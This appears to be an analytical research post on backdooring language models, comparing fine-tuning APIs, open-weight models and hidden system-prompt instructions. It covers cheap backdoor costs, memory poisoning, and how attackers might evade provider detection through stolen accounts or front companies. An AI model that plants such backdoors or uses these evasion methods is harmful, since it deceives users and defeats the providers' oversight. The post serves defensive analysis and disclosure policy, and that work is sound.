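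Criminals attack the users and makers of AI tools, but in the known cases they did not tamper with the model. In October 2026, Hall reported in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that someone had altered the official extension that connects Anthropic's coding agent to a popular code editor. The altered version tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to the user's computer. In June, according to the security company StepSecurity, an attacker added files to one of Microsoft's public code repositories, and these files would run automatically when a developer opened the repository in an AI coding tool. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories a few hours later.

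Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025) describes an earlier case in which attackers used OpenAI's API to send orders to malicious software. "Backdoor" here means a hidden way into a computer, and the attackers did not have to change a model. Investigators found that they had been inside the victim's network for several months.

Biased recommendations don't require fine-tuning either. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance chief who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post, which alters the memory of their AI assistant. Weeks later, the assistant strongly recommends a particular supplier, and the company signs a contract worth millions. To the finance chief, this would look the same as advice from a backdoored model.

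The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. A victim who finds a bad link in a model's answer may assume it was an ordinary mistake. Tracing the link to a backdoor would require the training file or the tuned model, and the provider might have deleted the relevant logs by then. Companies also have little reason to announce that a contractor deceived them.

Suppose that there have been n attacks, and that each had a chance q of becoming publicly known. The chance that none of them would be known is

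(1 − q)ⁿ

If each attack has a 5% chance of becoming public, there is about a 50% chance of hearing nothing after 13 attacks. The chance of hearing nothing falls to 3% after five attacks if each has a 50% chance of becoming public. A backdoor that wiped the computers of thousands of programmers would be hard to keep quiet, so attacks on that scale have probably not happened, but a few cases of slanted advice or stolen records could easily have gone unnoticed.

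## What fine-tuning access adds to an attacker's other options

A malicious operator can deceive users without training anything, because the operator writes the application's system prompt and runs the server that passes answers to users. An attacker who wants to change a model can download an open-weight one and train it without a provider monitoring the training. Fine-tuning a closed model is worth the trouble only when these easier methods work poorly for the attacker's goal.

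### Hidden instructions and altered answers

Fine-tuning adds little when the attacker runs the application, as FAR AI's two fictional applications show. Alice could have made PoliticsBot hostile to Hillary Clinton with an instruction in its system prompt. For CodeHelp, ordinary code on her server would have worked better than fine-tuning. It could have added the malicious link to every answer after the model finished writing, whereas her tuned GPT-4 included the link only some of the time. OpenAI would have no record of the added link, because it sees only what the model writes. Code can also select victims more precisely, because the server can check who is logged in instead of relying on the model to detect a trigger.

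An attacker who puts instructions in the system prompt or alters the application's code leaves the attack where someone can read it. The provider receives the system prompt with every request, and users sometimes persuade a chatbot to reveal it. Altered code stays in the application's files, where another programmer may find it. This exposure hardly matters to an attacker who works alone, but it does matter if someone else owns or reviews the application.

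Suppose a bank commissions a tool for summarising contracts and demands the source code, the system prompt and a log of requests before it pays. The bank could find a hidden instruction or a dishonest rule in that material, but not a behaviour trained into the model. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) makes the same distinction. Logs let a company audit prompts and answers, but they don't show how fine-tuning has changed the weights. If the trigger had already appeared, the bank's log would contain the bad answer but no sign of its cause.

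A contractor who plans to leave has a similar reason to plant a backdoor through fine-tuning. A successor may rewrite the prompt and much of the code but keep the tuned model, because replacing it costs money and could change answers that customers like.

A rough calculation shows how thorough the client's review has to be before training pays off. Let i be the chance that the review finds a hidden instruction or rule, d the chance that the provider catches the malicious tuning job, and a the share of triggered requests on which the backdoor works. If a hidden rule that escapes the review always works, training gives the attacker better odds when

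(1 − d) × a > 1 − i

The backdoor that Qi and colleagues put into GPT-3.5 Turbo worked 63.3% of the time. At that rate, i has to exceed 37% if the provider catches no malicious jobs. If the provider catches 56% of them, about the rate Egler's auditor achieved with all its tools, i has to exceed 72%. The 63.3% and 56% figures come from different models and attacks, so the result is only a rough guide. It suggests fine-tuning suits an attacker who expects a serious review from the client and a weak one from the provider.

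As a simple defence, the client can ask which model the application calls and insist on the base model. If the task needs fine-tuning, the client can run the job itself.

### Backdoors for $100 or less

People who hold a model's weights can backdoor it very cheaply. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) describes training a small open-weight model on a desktop computer to leak confidential drug research by email. The email tool in the test did not actually send anything. A month later, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear spent about an hour and less than $100 making an open-weight model write vulnerable code. *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026), which links to her thread on X, reports that she also found large models easier to change than small ones.

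Other reports give even lower prices. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada planted the same backdoor in five coding models from four companies for about $30 in computing. In tests on 941 prompts, all five misbehaved whenever the trigger was present and never without it. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude models edit the weights of five models that read both images and text, for less than $30 each. The backdoors worked on 93% to 100% of test images in content moderation, and 78% to 100% in tasks that involved reading text. One of the six content moderation runs failed because the Claude agent's own safety filter stopped it.

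Several of these researchers are tied to companies that benefit if customers worry about backdoors. Kaplan's company, Origin, monitors what AI agents do on a customer's computers, and Mada's company, AISLE, offers protected AI systems to security teams. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) describes Paxton-Fear as a university lecturer who is also an advocate for Semgrep. But Dabholkar and colleagues, who work at two American universities, found similar costs, so the prices are credible.

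The main advantage of open-weight models to an attacker is the absence of a provider's checks, not price, since tuning a closed model can cost even less. Holding the weights also makes more advanced methods possible. Kaplan cites a theoretical result by Goldwasser and colleagues that some machine-learning models can contain backdoors that no one can detect in practice, even with full access to the weights. It is unclear how far this applies to language models, but an API customer who can only upload examples couldn't try to plant such a backdoor.

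An attacker can also tamper with an open-weight model and share the file with strangers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) points out that people have a strong incentive to share models because training is expensive. Mada describes an earlier demonstration, PoisonGPT, in which a model that spread a falsehood appeared on a public site and looked just like the original. Kaplan argues that running such a model on a trusted company's servers doesn't help, because the host runs whatever is in the weights.

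An attacker who publishes a poisoned open model still needs somebody to choose it over the original. In July 2026, Semgrep knew of no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Publishing the weights also lets anyone inspect them. Microsoft has released research towards a scanner that could check open-weight models in large numbers. Dabholkar and colleagues asked an AI agent to look for backdoors in weights, and it flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones. However, they had made those backdoors with the same editing technique. An API attacker has fewer possible inspectors to fear, because only the provider can inspect the weights of a tuned closed model, but the provider also sees everything the attacker does through the API.

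### How far tunable closed models trail

By late 2026, the best open-weight models had overtaken those that OpenAI's customers could fine-tune, so getting a better model was no longer a good reason for an attacker to put up with OpenAI's checks.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap in days. For a model with score s on a common index, Raschka finds T(s), the first day on which any publicly available closed model reached that score. On day D, the model's lag is

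D − T(s)

On 3 December 2026, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

The same definition gives a minimum lag for an old closed model. A model released on day R reached its own score by that day, so T(s) is no later than R and the lag is at least D − R. For GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, the minimum lag is almost 600 days.

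| Model | Who can train it further | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone with enough hardware | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Anyone with enough hardware | 177 days |
| GPT-5 | Customers invited by Microsoft, by reinforcement only | At least 480 days |
| GPT-4.1 | Existing customers of OpenAI and Microsoft | Almost 600 days or more |

Other estimates of the open-weight gap are larger, but even the largest of these, ten months, is about half of GPT-4.1's minimum lag. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. The private benchmarks may be the better guide, since developers can't train on questions they haven't seen.

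The comparison is less certain for other providers. After OpenAI's announcement in May, Tessl reported that businesses could still tune Google's Gemini models, and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon. If either company offers a recent model for tuning, an attacker might gain more there.

The model with the smallest capability gap is also not the one with the lowest price. Mada's largest target had 117 billion parameters, while Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion. At two bytes per parameter, Ergo's weights take up 2.2 terabytes, which fills 28 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each before any training starts. Compressing the weights would reduce the memory needed, and an attacker could rent the chips, but renting creates an account and a payment record with another company. A customer of a fine-tuning API avoids this hardware expense.

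Many attackers don't need the best model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. A criminal who wants that kind of help has little reason to fine-tune GPT-4.1 and leave evidence with OpenAI.

Fine-tuning a closed model can still help an attacker reach systems that use closed models. A client may accept only OpenAI's models, or a company may already depend on one. An attacker who wants to harm that company has to work with the model it uses.

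| Attacker's goal | Hidden instructions or altered code | Open-weight model | What tuning a closed model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceive users of the attacker's own application | Usually enough | Works if the model is good enough | Little |
| Get private help with a crime | Works only if the model's refusals fail | Works with no provider watching | A closed model's abilities, in view of its provider |
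| Deceive a client who reads the prompts and code | A careful review should find them | Works if the client accepts such a model | Concealment, unless the client questions the tuning |
| Sabotage an employer after leaving | A successor may remove them | Works if the employer runs one | A lasting backdoor in a closed model the employer relies on |
| Reach strangers without running an application | Does not work alone | Works if people download the file | Very little, since nobody can download the result |

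### What the attacker leaves with the provider

To fine-tune a closed model, an attacker needs an account and a means of payment, and has to give the provider the whole training file. In a backdoor case, the file is unusually good evidence because it may contain both the trigger and the misbehaviour, so it can show intent as well as cause. The provider can also use it to search logs for victims and other customers' files for similar examples. If the customer has deleted the file, or the provider has removed it under its own retention rules, the tuned model may still be available to examine.

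An operator who relies on hidden instructions also leaves an account and some logs, but no training file. An attacker who publishes an open-weight model may leave only a user name on a download site.

An even bigger disadvantage for the attacker is that the provider can switch off a tuned model for everyone at once. A download site can remove a poisoned file, but it can't recall copies people already have. If 10,000 people had downloaded the file and 90% of them acted on a warning, 1,000 copies would remain in use. A tuned closed model also stops working when its provider retires the base model, while a downloaded file can be used indefinitely.

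An attacker could answer that the account needn't be in the attacker's name. With a stolen account, the payment trail leads to the victim. It also gets around the limits on new customers, because the victim may already have access to fine-tuning. But a thief has to keep the account for as long as the backdoored model is in use. If the owner has a chance g of noticing the theft each day, the chance that the thief still has access after T days is

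(1 − g)ᵀ

Suppose g, the daily chance that someone who steals an account loses access to it, is 2% (an invented figure). The thief would almost certainly have time to train a model, since a job takes hours at most, but would have only a 30% chance of still having access after 60 days. The owner may notice a strange bill, an unfamiliar model in the account or an email about a failed safety test. Stealing an account makes more sense if its owner is the target, because the thief could tune a model and make the owner's application call it, and the owner would go on paying for it.

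A front company can last longer because it has no legitimate owner who might notice the fraud. Since OpenAI no longer accepts new tuning customers, the attacker would have to use an established one, perhaps by buying a small company that already has access. To tune GPT-5 through Microsoft, the front company would have to get an invitation. Either route would take much more money and patience than the training, which is cheap, but a government agency or a large criminal group might have both.

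Using stolen accounts or front companies makes attackers harder to identify, which lowers their risk of prosecution. But the provider can still read the training file, audit the model or switch it off, so the attack could still end early.

### Whether researchers should publish working attacks

Researchers have differed in how much they release. Kaplan put the entire setup on GitHub and let readers try the backdoored model in a web browser. Dabholkar and colleagues also released their materials, including the full instructions they gave the agents. Mada used a harmless marker where a criminal would put a real vulnerability, to avoid giving readers something they could use in an attack, and promised another post on detecting backdoored models. Mada's post still describes the composition of the training data in some detail.

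Withholding the training file makes particular sense for attacks through a fine-tuning API, because the file is nearly the whole attack. The provider supplies the training method and the hardware, so anyone with a working published file needs hardly any skill to repeat the result. OpenAI's filters let through the original insecure-code file when the outside group used it to repeat Betley's experiment. That group meant no harm, but a criminal could have uploaded the same file.

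An API attacker who copies a tested file also avoids failed attempts that the provider could detect. If each attempt has a 20% chance of detection, an attacker who needs five attempts to develop a working file has a 33% chance of avoiding detection, while one who copies a working file and needs one attempt has an 80% chance. Warning the provider in advance may not be enough to offset this advantage. Halawi's team gave OpenAI more than 90 days' notice, but if Davies and colleagues are right that no check on individual examples can be sufficient, some weaknesses can't be fixed quickly.

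The argument for publishing attacks is that defenders need them to measure how well a check works. Egler and colleagues could test their auditor on eight kinds of malicious job because earlier researchers had described how such attacks work, and some of their innocent test data came from Betley's team. Youstra and colleagues' probe did poorly until they trained it on examples of disguised requests. Publication can also convince people that a problem deserves money and attention. *The Trigger in the Haystack* cites Souly and colleagues' result as one reason to worry about backdoors, and Fortune (2025) presented that study as a warning that stronger defences were needed.

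Secrecy may also protect less than it used to. Most of the attacks by the Claude agents in Dabholkar's experiments succeeded, even though the agents had no internet access to look up earlier papers. This evidence is imperfect because the models may have learned about backdoors in training, and the researchers gave them an outline to follow. Still, a capable AI assistant makes an attacker less dependent on finding the right paper, and it doesn't help a defender who lacks test cases.

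Some of the disagreement is about how defenders should respond. Microsoft researchers argue in TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* that weights should be inspected as carefully as software. Semgrep wants independent auditors, because nobody can yet reverse engineer a model reliably. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that the remedy is proof of a model's origin, repeatable training and seals that reveal tampering. A closed-model provider could offer much of this today by giving a client a signed record of the base model, training file and settings used to produce a tuned model. Kaplan objects that such records identify a model's supplier but can't show what the model will do. A record that identified the training file would still give the bank in the earlier example something to inspect.

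The case for publishing ready-made attacks is stronger for open-weight models than for fine-tuning APIs. Anyone who downloads a model may have to defend against a backdoor, and no private mailing list could reach everyone who does. Only a handful of companies sell fine-tuning of closed models, so researchers could publish an API attack's success rate, its detection rate and any defence that worked, and give the training file only to those companies and to other researchers who apply for it. OpenAI has already given outside researchers special access to fine-tuning, so private cooperation is possible.

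A bug bounty, which pays people who report faults privately, could reward this work. But bounties suit faults that a company can fix, and a provider might pay for a report of a weakness it can't fix and then hide it from customers. A fixed publication date would limit that risk. Restricting the files would still make it harder for an unknown researcher with no ties to a provider to check whether the company's defences worked.
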